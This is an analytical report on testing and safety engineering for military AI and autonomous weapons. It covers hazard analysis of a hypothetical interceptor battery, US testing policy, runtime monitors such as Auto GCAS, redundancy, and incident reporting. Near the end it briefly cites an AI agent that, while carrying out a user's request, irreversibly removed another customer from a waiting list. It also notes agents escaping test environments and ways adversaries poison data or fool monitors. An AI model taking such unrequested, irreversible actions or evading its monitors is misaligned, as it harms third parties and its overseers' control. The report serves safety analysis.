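Strictly, the count of failure-free trials restarts whenever the software changes. If engineers change one rule in a rule-based program and show that the rest does not depend on it, they can keep some of the old evidence. Retraining a learned component may change its response to any input, so much less of the old evidence still applies. A team that retrained its model every week would need more than 400,000 trials a day to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million for each version.

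Moving a system to a new place can invalidate its test results even when the software stays the same, because the old trials no longer represent the conditions of use. Developers can simulate millions of trials in conditions they choose, but the results hold for the real world only if the simulator includes whatever causes the failure. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who studies autonomous systems, uses the experience of driverless cars to argue in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026) that real-world tests are essential for finding hidden failures and that relying only on simulation could lead to catastrophic oversights. She recommends physical test ranges for AI weapons and shared international test procedures.

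An enemy weakens the evidence in a different way, by breaking the rule of three's assumption that future cases will arise the same way the test cases did. An enemy who finds the one image in a million that deceives a classifier can paint it on every drone. ARI lists several ways to exploit learned components, including corrupting the training data, crafting deceptive inputs and manipulating a system's behaviour. The failure rate under such attacks depends on what the enemy knows and does, so random trials cannot measure it, however many are run.

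### Three analyses of one drone-interceptor battery

In hazard analysis, engineers try to find dangers by reasoning about a system instead of waiting for them to appear in a test. Suppose an air-defence battery protects an air base from attack drones. Its radar finds an approaching object, and a learned classifier identifies the object's type from camera images. The base's operations centre sends the battery a list of friendly flights. If the object is a type the enemy uses and matches no flight on the list, the fire-control program starts a ten-second countdown and then launches an interceptor, unless the operator stops it.

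Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts. For each one, the analyst writes down how it could fail, what would follow and how the crew would notice:

| Part | Failure | Effect | How the crew would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Loses an object | An attack drone may get through | The track disappears |
| Classifier | Mistakes a friendly drone for an enemy type | The battery may fire at it | Only by checking another source |
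| Link to the operations centre | Stops delivering the list | New friendly flights look unknown | A warning, if the designers included one |

In a table of possible failures, analysts usually score each row for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and deal with the worst rows first. This is a thorough way to find weak parts and missing warnings. But each row covers only one failure, so analysts can miss a combination of two or three that each look minor alone.

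A fault tree starts with the accident, such as "the interceptor hits a friendly drone", and works backwards to its causes. The analyst links causes with AND where all must occur and OR where any one is enough. The interceptor hits a friendly drone of a type the enemy does not use only if the classifier is wrong, the flight is missing from the list and the operator fails to step in. If the probabilities of these events are 2 percent, 1 percent and 10 percent, and the events are independent, the probability of a hit is 1 in 50,000.

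If the operator identifies friendly aircraft from the same list, he has no reason to object when a flight is missing from it, so the third probability rises from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. The risk becomes about 1 in 5,000, ten times the first estimate. A fault tree can represent this dependence only if the analyst has noticed it. Otherwise the analysis still produces 1 in 50,000, which looks precise and doesn't show that anything was left out.

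STPA, Leveson's method, starts from control instead of failure. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here, one loss is the destruction of a friendly aircraft, and the hazard is a launch against one.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning who or what gives each command and what information comes back. The operations centre controls the list, the fire-control program controls the launcher, and the operator can stop a launch.
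3. Find unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. One unsafe action is to delete a flight from the list while the aircraft is still in the air.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, including cases in which every part does what its designers intended.

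The fourth step might produce this scenario. The operations centre's software deletes each flight from the list at its scheduled landing time, because an enemy drone could be mistaken for a friendly flight if old entries remained. One evening a damaged aircraft blocks the runway, and a friendly drone is still circling when the software deletes its entry. The drone is a commercial model that both armies fly, so the classifier correctly identifies it as a type the enemy uses. The fire-control program finds no matching flight and starts the countdown. The operator looks at the list, sees no friendly flights nearby and lets the launch go ahead.

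No component has failed, since the software follows its specification, the classifier is correct and the operator follows procedure. The danger comes from the design's assumption that a flight missing from the list is not friendly. Sailors aboard the Vincennes relied on a similar assumption when they looked for a delayed airliner in a schedule. Analysts using STPA turn this finding into a requirement that the software keep a flight on the list until someone confirms that it has landed.

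A good analyst could also have found this scenario with FMEA or fault tree analysis, since "flight missing from the list" can appear in either. But both methods encourage the analyst to attribute the missing entry to a fault, such as a broken link. STPA explicitly requires the analyst to consider how a correct deletion could be dangerous.

### How the methods compare in practice

The evidence that STPA finds more is encouraging but limited. In a 2015 experiment, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply the three methods to anti-lock brakes, train doors and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements than the other two, but beginners took longer to use it. In a later case study by Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues, FMEA and STPA gave similar results on a car's collision-avoidance system.

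Leveson has described two stronger cases. In a comparison by EPRI, specialists applied several methods to a nuclear plant design, and only STPA identified the scenario behind a real accident unknown to the analysts. In the other, two people applied STPA to the US ballistic missile defence system shortly before deployment. They found so many ways it could launch an interceptor by mistake that the agency delayed deployment by six months to correct them. These are professional analyses of real systems, so they are more relevant than a student experiment. But Leveson invented STPA, and finding the scenario behind one past accident does not show how many other dangers an analysis has missed.

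Learned components are hard to analyze with any of the three methods. An FMEA can list "wrong label" as a failure, but there is no list of causes for a classifier's mistakes comparable to the known ways a radar wears out. A fault tree needs a probability for the wrong label, which changes with the weather and how the enemy paints its equipment. STPA requires analysts to identify a controller's model of the world and why it might be wrong, but nobody can determine a neural network's model of the world from its design.

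Larwood and colleagues adapt failure analysis to this problem by examining each exchange between a person and an AI system. The analyst asks, among other things, whether the output is accurate, whether its errors follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, and how performance changes near the limits of the conditions the system was designed for. In their hypothetical example, an AI assistant recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If controllers cannot understand the recommendations, they may start to ignore the assistant or accept its advice anyway. The analyst then looks for causes earlier in the process, such as unusual data or a sequence that changes with every small change in input.

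These questions reveal dangers that an accuracy score does not show. The paper illustrates the method but does not test whether it finds more dangers than other methods do. It also acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to check whether designers have correctly described the conditions in which a system will work. A warning that the system is reaching the limits of those conditions helps only if the system can detect those limits.

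### What US policy requires

The main US rules on testing autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software and realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, regardless of how the Pentagon buys the weapon. The tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", but nobody can tell when such an analysis is complete. The directive asks developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission, but it sets no maximum failure rate.

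The directive requires "appropriate" further tests after a system changes, to confirm that its safety features still work. This includes changes that result from machine learning (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive also requires tests to confirm that AI software can be reprogrammed quickly on new data. Both requirements are reasonable, and a unit needs to correct a dangerous error soon after finding it. But each quick correction reduces the value of the earlier tests.

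The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use. The hypothetical battery would probably be exempt, because the directive waives this approval for operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target only equipment, not people. The battery would still have to pass its tests. This exemption and the missile defence exemption in the House bill on human authority both cover the kind of weapon responsible for the best-documented shootdowns.

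The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. A provision recorded in ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July, and no new version seems to have become public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it. The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also calls for rigorous testing, standard test methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range.

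Congress may put some of the requirements into law. Democratic senators Coons and Reed introduced a bill on the review and verification of autonomous weapons and military AI (Coons and Reed, 2026). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed the framework in its draft of the annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The incident reports could be the most useful part, because they would begin to supply the failure records that researchers lack.

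### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who develop and buy them. The office oversees standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programs and decides which data military units must collect after a weapon enters service. It can also direct further tests when an update gives a system a new way of operating.

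In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. His memo said that a review had found redundant work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless.

The armed services still run most tests themselves, so the staff cut did not end testing, and no public evidence links it to a particular accident. But it probably weakened independent checking, which matters because a service that wants its new weapon soon has less reason than an outside office to ask for another month of trials. Frequent software updates also require more decisions about what to retest, and the office now has half as many people to make them.

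### The argument over faster fielding

Delay can also harm people. If drones are already attacking a base, every month without an interceptor exposes the people there to a known danger, while the interceptor's rare errors are only a possibility. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo that applies this reasoning. The memo requires officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. This is a useful correction if reviewers used to ignore the harm from delay. But requiring officials to explain only refusals gives them a reason to approve, so a fair record would also list the risks of acting too soon.

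CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for speed on different grounds, saying that Russia learns from every engagement with its autonomous drones and that the United States cannot keep up by deliberating. It recommends that the US military start experimenting now, in its own exercises, and analyse performance after each mission. It also recommends extending the directive to software that selects targets and directs weapons, which would bring more of the targeting chain under the directive's testing rules.

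Some critics worry about the harm that hastily fielded systems could do before the military learns from using them. In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking US troops, and whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also warned that an adversary might deliberately trigger an accident with a hastily fielded system to make a host country restrict US access to its bases. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said during the company's dispute with the Pentagon that frontier AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* adds that no such use was publicly known.

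ARI wants AI systems to be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to document their tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses. ARI reasons that once a system is in service, the conditions for supervising it are largely fixed. The evidence is mixed, because a model is easier to change than the equipment and habits around it. Engineers retrained Maven's models overnight when they failed in Ukraine, but the Navy was still correcting Aegis's IFF defect a year after the Gettysburg shootdown.

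CSIS asks for experiments in exercises and Cummings asks for physical test ranges, and both would produce data on failures before anyone depends on the weapon. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of this evidence a force needs before it uses a weapon where a mistake would kill someone. The Patriot case suggests that more testing alone is not enough, because the Army did not fully act on the results it already had.

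### Which of the battery's risks have numbers

For the invented battery, engineers can estimate the rates of failures that happen often enough to count. If the classifier mislabels 40 of 2,000 friendly drones in a test, its error rate in those conditions is about 2 percent, probably between 1.4 and 2.7 percent. They can estimate the rates of radar breakdowns and lost links the same way.

Realistic exercises can only put an upper limit on the rate of a failure that has never happened. If the complete battery gets through 600 of them without firing at a friendly drone, the rule of three puts the rate below 0.5 percent. With 50 friendly flights a day, a rate at that limit would mean one wrongful launch every four days. The true rate may be far lower, but 600 exercises are too few to show it.

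Analysts cannot give a defensible number for other risks, such as the effect of next month's retraining, a deception the enemy has not yet tried, or a combination that no analyst has listed, as the circling drone was before someone thought of it. These risks could include the worst accidents, because cascade sizes can be heavy-tailed. A fault tree's total of 1 in 50,000 covers only the events on the tree. A commander may still decide to use the battery, since an undefended base is dangerous too, but should know that the total leaves out these other risks when comparing it with the risk of waiting.

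## Engineering measures that keep a failure from spreading

Nobody can calculate the probability of a fault that no analyst has thought of, but engineers can limit the damage it does. A fuse cuts the current whatever caused the overload. Measures against cascades change how often a first fault occurs, how many further faults it causes, how quickly these follow, or how much harm results at the end. In the branching model, with a branching ratio λ below 1, three of these multiply:

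expected harm = number of first faults × 1/(1 − λ) × harm per fault

The formula omits speed, which determines how far a cascade spreads before someone can step in. Thapa and colleagues therefore include the time between detecting a failure and containing it in their criteria for judging AI in infrastructure.

### Three measures in a targeting loop

In the illustrative targeting loop, each false damage report led on average to 0.9 more, so one false report grew to ten. Suppose the force takes three measures:

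- Better sensors halve the number of false reports that start a cascade.
- A check against an independent source stops a third of the wrong targets, which lowers λ from 0.9 to 0.6.
- The software stops after two trips round the loop until a person has reviewed the list and removed the remaining errors.

The table shows the expected number of false reports for each one that would have started a cascade before. The last column repeats the calculation for hurried staff, with λ at 1.05.

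| Measure | λ starts at 0.9 | λ starts at 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No limit |
| Better sensors | 5 | No limit |
| Independent check | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Stop after two trips | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| All three | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Better sensors are the least useful measure here, because they leave λ unchanged. Stopping after two trips works almost equally well in both columns, so it is useful when nobody has measured λ. The independent check also leaves λ unchanged if it relies on the same outdated record as the target list.

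### Data checks and staged updates

Putting an expiry date on each record makes old data less likely to start a cascade. Aviation authorities publish changes to navigation data on a 28-day cycle, so a crew can see whether its database is current. If 2 percent of the sites in a target database changed their use each year, about 18 percent of the entries would be wrong after ten years without a review. With a yearly review, an average of about 1 percent would be wrong at any time. Reviewing 10,000 sites a year at two hours each would take about 12 full-time analysts.

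Permissions can also go out of date. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, warns that an attacker can exploit a permission that the software checks only at start-up. It recommends expiry timers on authority that one AI agent delegates to another.

Source checks stop errors passing from one program to the next. If every report identifies the sensor it came from, a fusion program can recognise two reports of the same detection and count the detection once. Xing and Lin propose checkpoints at which a planning program accepts a model's output only if it passes certain tests, such as a limit on uncertainty. Otherwise the output goes to a person or a fallback. The uncertainty limit would have done little to catch errors in the Air Force's experimental program, whose confidence was high even when it was wrong.

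In a staged release, engineers install an update on a few machines and watch them before installing it on the rest. CrowdStrike adopted this method for its configuration files after the 2024 failure. If the company had first sent the faulty file to 1 percent of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Testing an update on a few units first is less likely to catch a rare fault. If the fault appears in one unit in 1,000 each day, a week's trial on 50 units has only about a 30 percent chance of revealing it. The other units also keep their old faults during the trial, which could be dangerous in a war if the update corrects a weakness the enemy is using.

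Rollback returns a system to an earlier version, but only if the machine still works well enough to install it. Many of CrowdStrike's customers had to repair computers by hand, and Knight Capital increased its losses when it tried to restore its old software. Rollback also doesn't undo what the software has already done. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI agent that, while carrying out a user's request, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

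### Separation and automatic disconnection

Physically separate networks share no active equipment, such as switches or computers, while logically separate networks share equipment and use software settings to keep their traffic apart. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) and its partners advised operators of critical infrastructure to separate their vital control systems physically where they can. They called settings such as virtual networks "minimally effective" and accepted them only as a temporary measure.

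They also want operators to be able to disconnect vital systems in a crisis and keep them running. In their example, a fictional electricity company first blocks staff who work from home, then blocks remote access from its own offices. Next it cuts all links between office and control networks, then the less important links between control networks, and finally isolates the vital systems completely. The company decides beforehand what will trigger each step. It should test the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one alone may not reveal how it depends on the others.

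Isolation means more manual work, missed security updates and more reliance on portable drives, which can carry malicious software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants operators to prepare for weeks or months of isolation, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. Few operators seem ready. Only 15 percent of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

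Separation removes connections that a system doesn't need, such as the path from NORAD's test software to its live display. It cannot block a wrong label sent over a connection the system needs, as in the harbour example.

Some systems automatically disconnect parts after a failure begins. Load shedding does this by cutting off some customers so that the rest keep power. In the example of four lines that supply a town with 300 MW, cutting 30 MW immediately after line A failed would have left each remaining line carrying 90 MW, within its limit. If the operators had waited until only line D was working, they would have had to cut 100 MW.

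Islanding splits a grid into parts that can each balance their own supply and demand. During the Iberian blackout, the lines to France disconnected and almost all the rest of Europe kept power, but Spain and Portugal lost the support of the larger grid.

Disconnection can also make a cascade worse. The Spanish power plants that disconnected each protected their own equipment but raised the voltage at the others. Before engineers let a component disconnect itself, they therefore need to know what the rest of the system will lose.

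### Limits on rate, area, time and number

Limiting how fast a system can act gives people time to respond. US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day. They did so four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time, though nobody can know how those days would have gone without the halts.

China introduced stock trading halts in January 2016, with a pause after a 5 percent fall and an end to the day's trading after 7 percent. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that night. A likely reason for the rapid fall is that traders rushed to sell before the next halt. In a military crisis, a commander who expects an agreed pause might similarly attack just before it begins.

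Limiting the number of engagements per approval limits the harm from a fault, even one that nobody predicted. A weapon that needs new approval after every two engagements can hit at most two wrong targets per approval, even if its classifier is always wrong. But 100 such weapons with the same defect could hit 200 wrong targets between them. The force would therefore also need a fleet-wide limit, such as an automatic pause for every weapon after one confirmed mistake.

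A system's software has to enforce its limits. The SEC found that the Knight Capital account that took on the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control linked that limit to outgoing orders. Knight lost more than $400 million.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons requires a weapon to complete its engagements within an area and a period that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. An area limit relies on navigation, so if false satellite signals shift a drone's calculated position by 200 metres, the boundary shifts too. A limit on the number of shots can be exploited, because an enemy who knows that a battery stops after two shots can send two cheap decoys first.

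### Runtime assurance, step by step

In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor takes over when a complex controller leaves safe limits. The usual form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers and update software on systems in operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Suppose a drone patrols the harbour and must never fly over the ferry terminal:

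1. The complex controller, a learned program, steers the drone. It flies well, but nobody can prove that it will always avoid the terminal.
2. The monitor compares the drone's position and speed with the terminal's boundary ten times a second.
3. The switching rule sets the distance at which the monitor takes over. At 20 metres a second, the drone needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A delay of 0.3 seconds adds 6 metres and an allowance for position error adds 5, so the monitor has to act at 51 metres.
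4. The simple backup brakes and hovers. It cannot patrol, but engineers can verify it because it does so little.

Engineers only have to prove that the monitor, the rule and the backup work, so they can retrain the learned controller without repeating the proof. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup does not need to match the main controller's abilities. For vehicles with more complicated motion, the monitor can calculate which positions the vehicle could reach in the next few seconds, if it can do so in time.

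The switching distance is a compromise. At 30 metres a second the drone would need 104 metres to stop, so a monitor with a fixed distance of 51 metres would act too late. A fixed distance of 150 metres would be safe at both speeds but would often make the drone stop unnecessarily. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a monitor that returns control once the system is safe and stable. Without some margin before the monitor returns control, control might keep switching between the two controllers at the boundary.

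*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that the task is much harder with several controllers. A drone that hovers to avoid the terminal may block another drone's path. The drones could collide even if each follows its own rule, unless the designers have also considered how the rules interact.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best evidence for this approach comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began installing on in-service F-16s in September 2014. A human pilot fills the role of the complex controller. The software predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored terrain map and calculates whether the aircraft could still pull up in time. When the last chance to pull up is near, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

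In May 2016 a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 under high acceleration. The aircraft's Auto GCAS software rolled it upright and recovered from the dive (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*; Air & Space Forces Magazine). The software needed only the aircraft's motion and the height of the ground, so it could work without detecting that the pilot was unconscious.

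Flying into the ground accounted for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that it can prevent 98 percent of such crashes. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save ten people and 14 aircraft over the life of the fleet, DefenceTalk reported, so it has already saved more people than expected.

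These counts come from the organisations that built the system, and each save depends on judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That judgement is hard to dispute if the pilot was unconscious, but less certain if the pilot was distracted. The 98 percent figure is an estimate of what the system can prevent, not a measured fall in deaths. Even so, a dozen recoveries in real flights are stronger evidence than most safety measures for AI have.

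Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a ground-collision avoidance system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command required the system to act only when necessary to prevent a collision, and the pilot can override it, as Defence Blog notes. The Air Force laboratory and its partners have also developed a combined system that prevents collisions with both the ground and other aircraft. Its monitor must also predict the other aircraft's path, which a map cannot provide.

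### Why a monitor cannot approve a target

Auto GCAS works because the danger is measurable, the terrain hardly changes and pulling up is almost always safer than hitting the ground. None of these conditions holds for deciding whether a building is a school or a barracks. Both may have a wall, a yard and several entrances. The distinction depends on who uses the building, which measurements of height or distance cannot establish.

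A monitor that could recognise a school would need image models, recent records and an understanding of daily activity. It would be about as complex as the system it checks, and engineers could not verify it either. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar limit in cloud computing. Runtime monitors can enforce exact conditions on a system's state, but checks on the meaning of a proposed change remain probabilistic.

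A simple monitor could still enforce part of the decision. It could block a strike outside the approved area, one based on expired data, or one within 200 metres of a listed school. These checks are worth having because they don't depend on the AI system's judgement. But someone has to update the list of schools, so it could have the same gap as the entry for Minab.

Cummings considers generative AI and AI agents highly unsuitable for weapons, partly because they cannot reliably verify their own work. Runtime assurance would normally address this by having an outside monitor check the system. In targeting, however, the monitor can check only limits such as area, time and the age of the data.

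### Holding fire can also kill

The backup controller also needs a safe state to put the system in. The patrol drone can hover, and a train can stop. A ship can stop firing at unknown aircraft, which protects any friendly ones among them, but it may then be hit by an incoming missile. A missile hit the Sheffield after staff elsewhere dismissed a warning.

Whether holding fire is safer depends on which mistakes are possible. Suppose a track is either a missile that would kill 20 sailors on average or a friendly jet with a crew of two. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths if the chance of a missile exceeds about 9 percent (2/22). If the alternative is an airliner carrying 290 people, the threshold is about 94 percent (290/310). Real decisions also involve the law, which protects civilians in ways that a count of lives does not. But the gap between these thresholds shows why no single default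 suits both a battery in a war zone with no civilian flights and a cruiser beside an airline route.

Designers can give an air-defence system options other than firing and holding fire. If a target's identity is uncertain, the system could warn the aircraft, track it with a second radar, jam it, or wait to use a shorter-range weapon. Each option allows some time, though waiting for the shorter-range weapon may leave only one chance to hit the target if it is a missile. A battery that faces an anti-radiation missile can also switch off its radar, which protects the battery but leaves a gap in the defence.

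A safe state is easier to find for most military software than for systems defending against an attack already under way, which are the hardest case. A planning program that stops produces no new targets, a logistics program can keep the previous schedule, and a patrol drone can usually return home. A solution designed for the hardest case should therefore not be the standard for all other systems.

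### Whether redundancy makes a system safer

In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan argued that adding backups, a common defence against failure, can make a dangerous system less safe because backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage people to take risks.

A backup can create a new way to produce a false alarm. The US kept a bomber circling above its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968, one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four nuclear bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with the bomber and the radar at once, which is what they expected to see after a Soviet attack.

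Spares can also hide faults. A backup computer can take over so smoothly that nobody notices the main one has failed. If the crew noticed immediately and repaired the fault in ten hours, the system would be without a spare for ten hours. If the crew checks for faults only at inspections 500 hours apart, the system runs without a spare for an average of 250 hours before anyone finds the fault, 25 times as long.

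Third, people who trust a backup may take more risks. The managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in 1986 were reassured by a second rubber seal in each rocket joint, but the cold stiffened both seals. A commander who knows that three programs have checked a target list may see less need to read it.

Engineers say that spares should differ from what they back up. According to *GURU*, the main common-cause concern with digital controls in nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the same idea to learned components, using different sensors or algorithms that should reduce shared failures. In the harbour, a radar and a patrol boat would add more protection than two more cameras.

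A backup with a different design works well against shared faults, as long as engineers don't assume that different designs fail independently. It addresses Sagan's other points less well. Two different systems will sometimes disagree, so designers need a rule for choosing between them, which adds complexity. An alert whenever the backup takes over would reveal faults that the backup would otherwise hide. Overconfidence is harder to prevent, because a better backup gives people more reason to rely on it.

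Sagan's case is strongest against spares that interact with the main system, like the extra programs in the AWS failure, and weakest against simple devices that can only stop or limit an action. The monitor in runtime assurance is mostly of this safer kind, although operators may still take more risks because it is there.

Redundancy also consumes computing power and energy. Xing and Lin suggest adding checks when the risk is high and reducing them when it is low. This saves resources but relies on a correct estimate of the risk. The entry for the school in Minab looked like one for an ordinary military site, so such a system might have given it fewer checks than it needed.

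### Guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical systems such as pumps, valves and power plants. The agencies warn that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

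Much of their advice concerns what happens when the AI fails. Operators should set thresholds at which control reverts to conventional automation or to people, and have staff regularly practice working without the AI. The control network should send data to the AI system without giving that system a standing connection back in. An AI program that predicts when a generator needs repair could then read vibration data, but an attacker who took over the program could not use the connection to stop the generator.

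The agencies also ask operators to consider whether older technology would do the job. This may be the simplest measure, because it avoids adding an AI component that could start a cascade.

They recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation where people are too slow, provided the system has predefined limits and a fallback. The two positions are compatible if conventional protection based on fixed rules can override the AI. For example, a learned program could suggest how to balance the grid, while a simple relay could still disconnect an overloaded line.

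The May 2026 guidance on AI agents is stricter in one respect, because it recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. It also recommends that designers make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. This is a sensible default unless many agents refer cases at once and staff can't check them all.

All this guidance is voluntary, and it contains no data on how many failures the measures have prevented. Several recommendations follow established practice in industrial safety, so the evidence for them comes mostly from experience with conventional control systems, not trials with AI.

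### Reporting incidents and near misses

Incident reports reduce first faults by letting one organisation correct a weakness that another has discovered. They could also supply the data needed to estimate λ. Suppose 20 near misses from the same cause usually precede an accident. If staff report each near miss with a probability of 2 percent, the chance of at least one warning is about 33 percent. With a reporting probability of 10 percent, that chance rises to 88 percent.

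People report more problems when they do not fear punishment. Since 1976, US pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to a system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A report helps only if someone acts on it, which did not happen with the warning from Davis-Besse or the Patriot test results.

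Incident reporting for AI is at an earlier stage. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It defines an incident as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's restrictions, and a near miss as an event that had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident.

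These definitions suit an agent that escapes its test environment, but they leave out much of what matters in a cascade. They don't cover a camera program that mislabels a fishing boat, because the program breaks no restriction, and they exclude actions that an attacker directs. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting with more than 400 participants, lists information sharing among the areas that need more work.

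The European Union's AI Act requires incident reports for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure but exempts systems used only for military purposes. Armed forces have their own systems for reporting accidents. In the United States, safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, which makes frank answers more likely but also keeps some evidence from outside researchers.

### Measures that armed forces use

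Armed forces are known to use several of these measures, although public sources seldom show how well they work:

| Measure | Known military use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Classified networks are separate from the public internet | Programs on one network can still share wrong data |
| Limits on area and time | US rules on autonomy require them for weapons | The actual limits are mostly secret |
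| Limits on number | Human approval for each engagement in many systems | No public rule for a whole fleet |
| Data expiry | Target databases warned of old information | Commanders could bypass the warnings |
| Different sources | Air defence combines radar, IFF and data links | The Gettysburg lost several at once |
| Separate test copies | The US Air Force's Kessel Run used them in 2021 | No public account of how Maven's models reach units |
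| Runtime assurance | Auto GCAS on F-16s and F-35s | Nothing comparable for identifying targets |

Commanders change the rules for firing as the danger changes. Under "weapons tight", Western air defence units may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Changing the rule is a simple way to control what a unit does when it cannot identify an aircraft, but it works only if the order reaches every unit. Even "weapons tight" does not protect an aircraft that has been wrongly identified as hostile.

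No armed force has said publicly that its targeting software blocks a strike when the data has expired, or that one confirmed error pauses every weapon running the same model. Both safeguards would be technically simple compared with training software to recognise a school. But they would also limit commanders' freedom of action, which may be a larger obstacle than the engineering.
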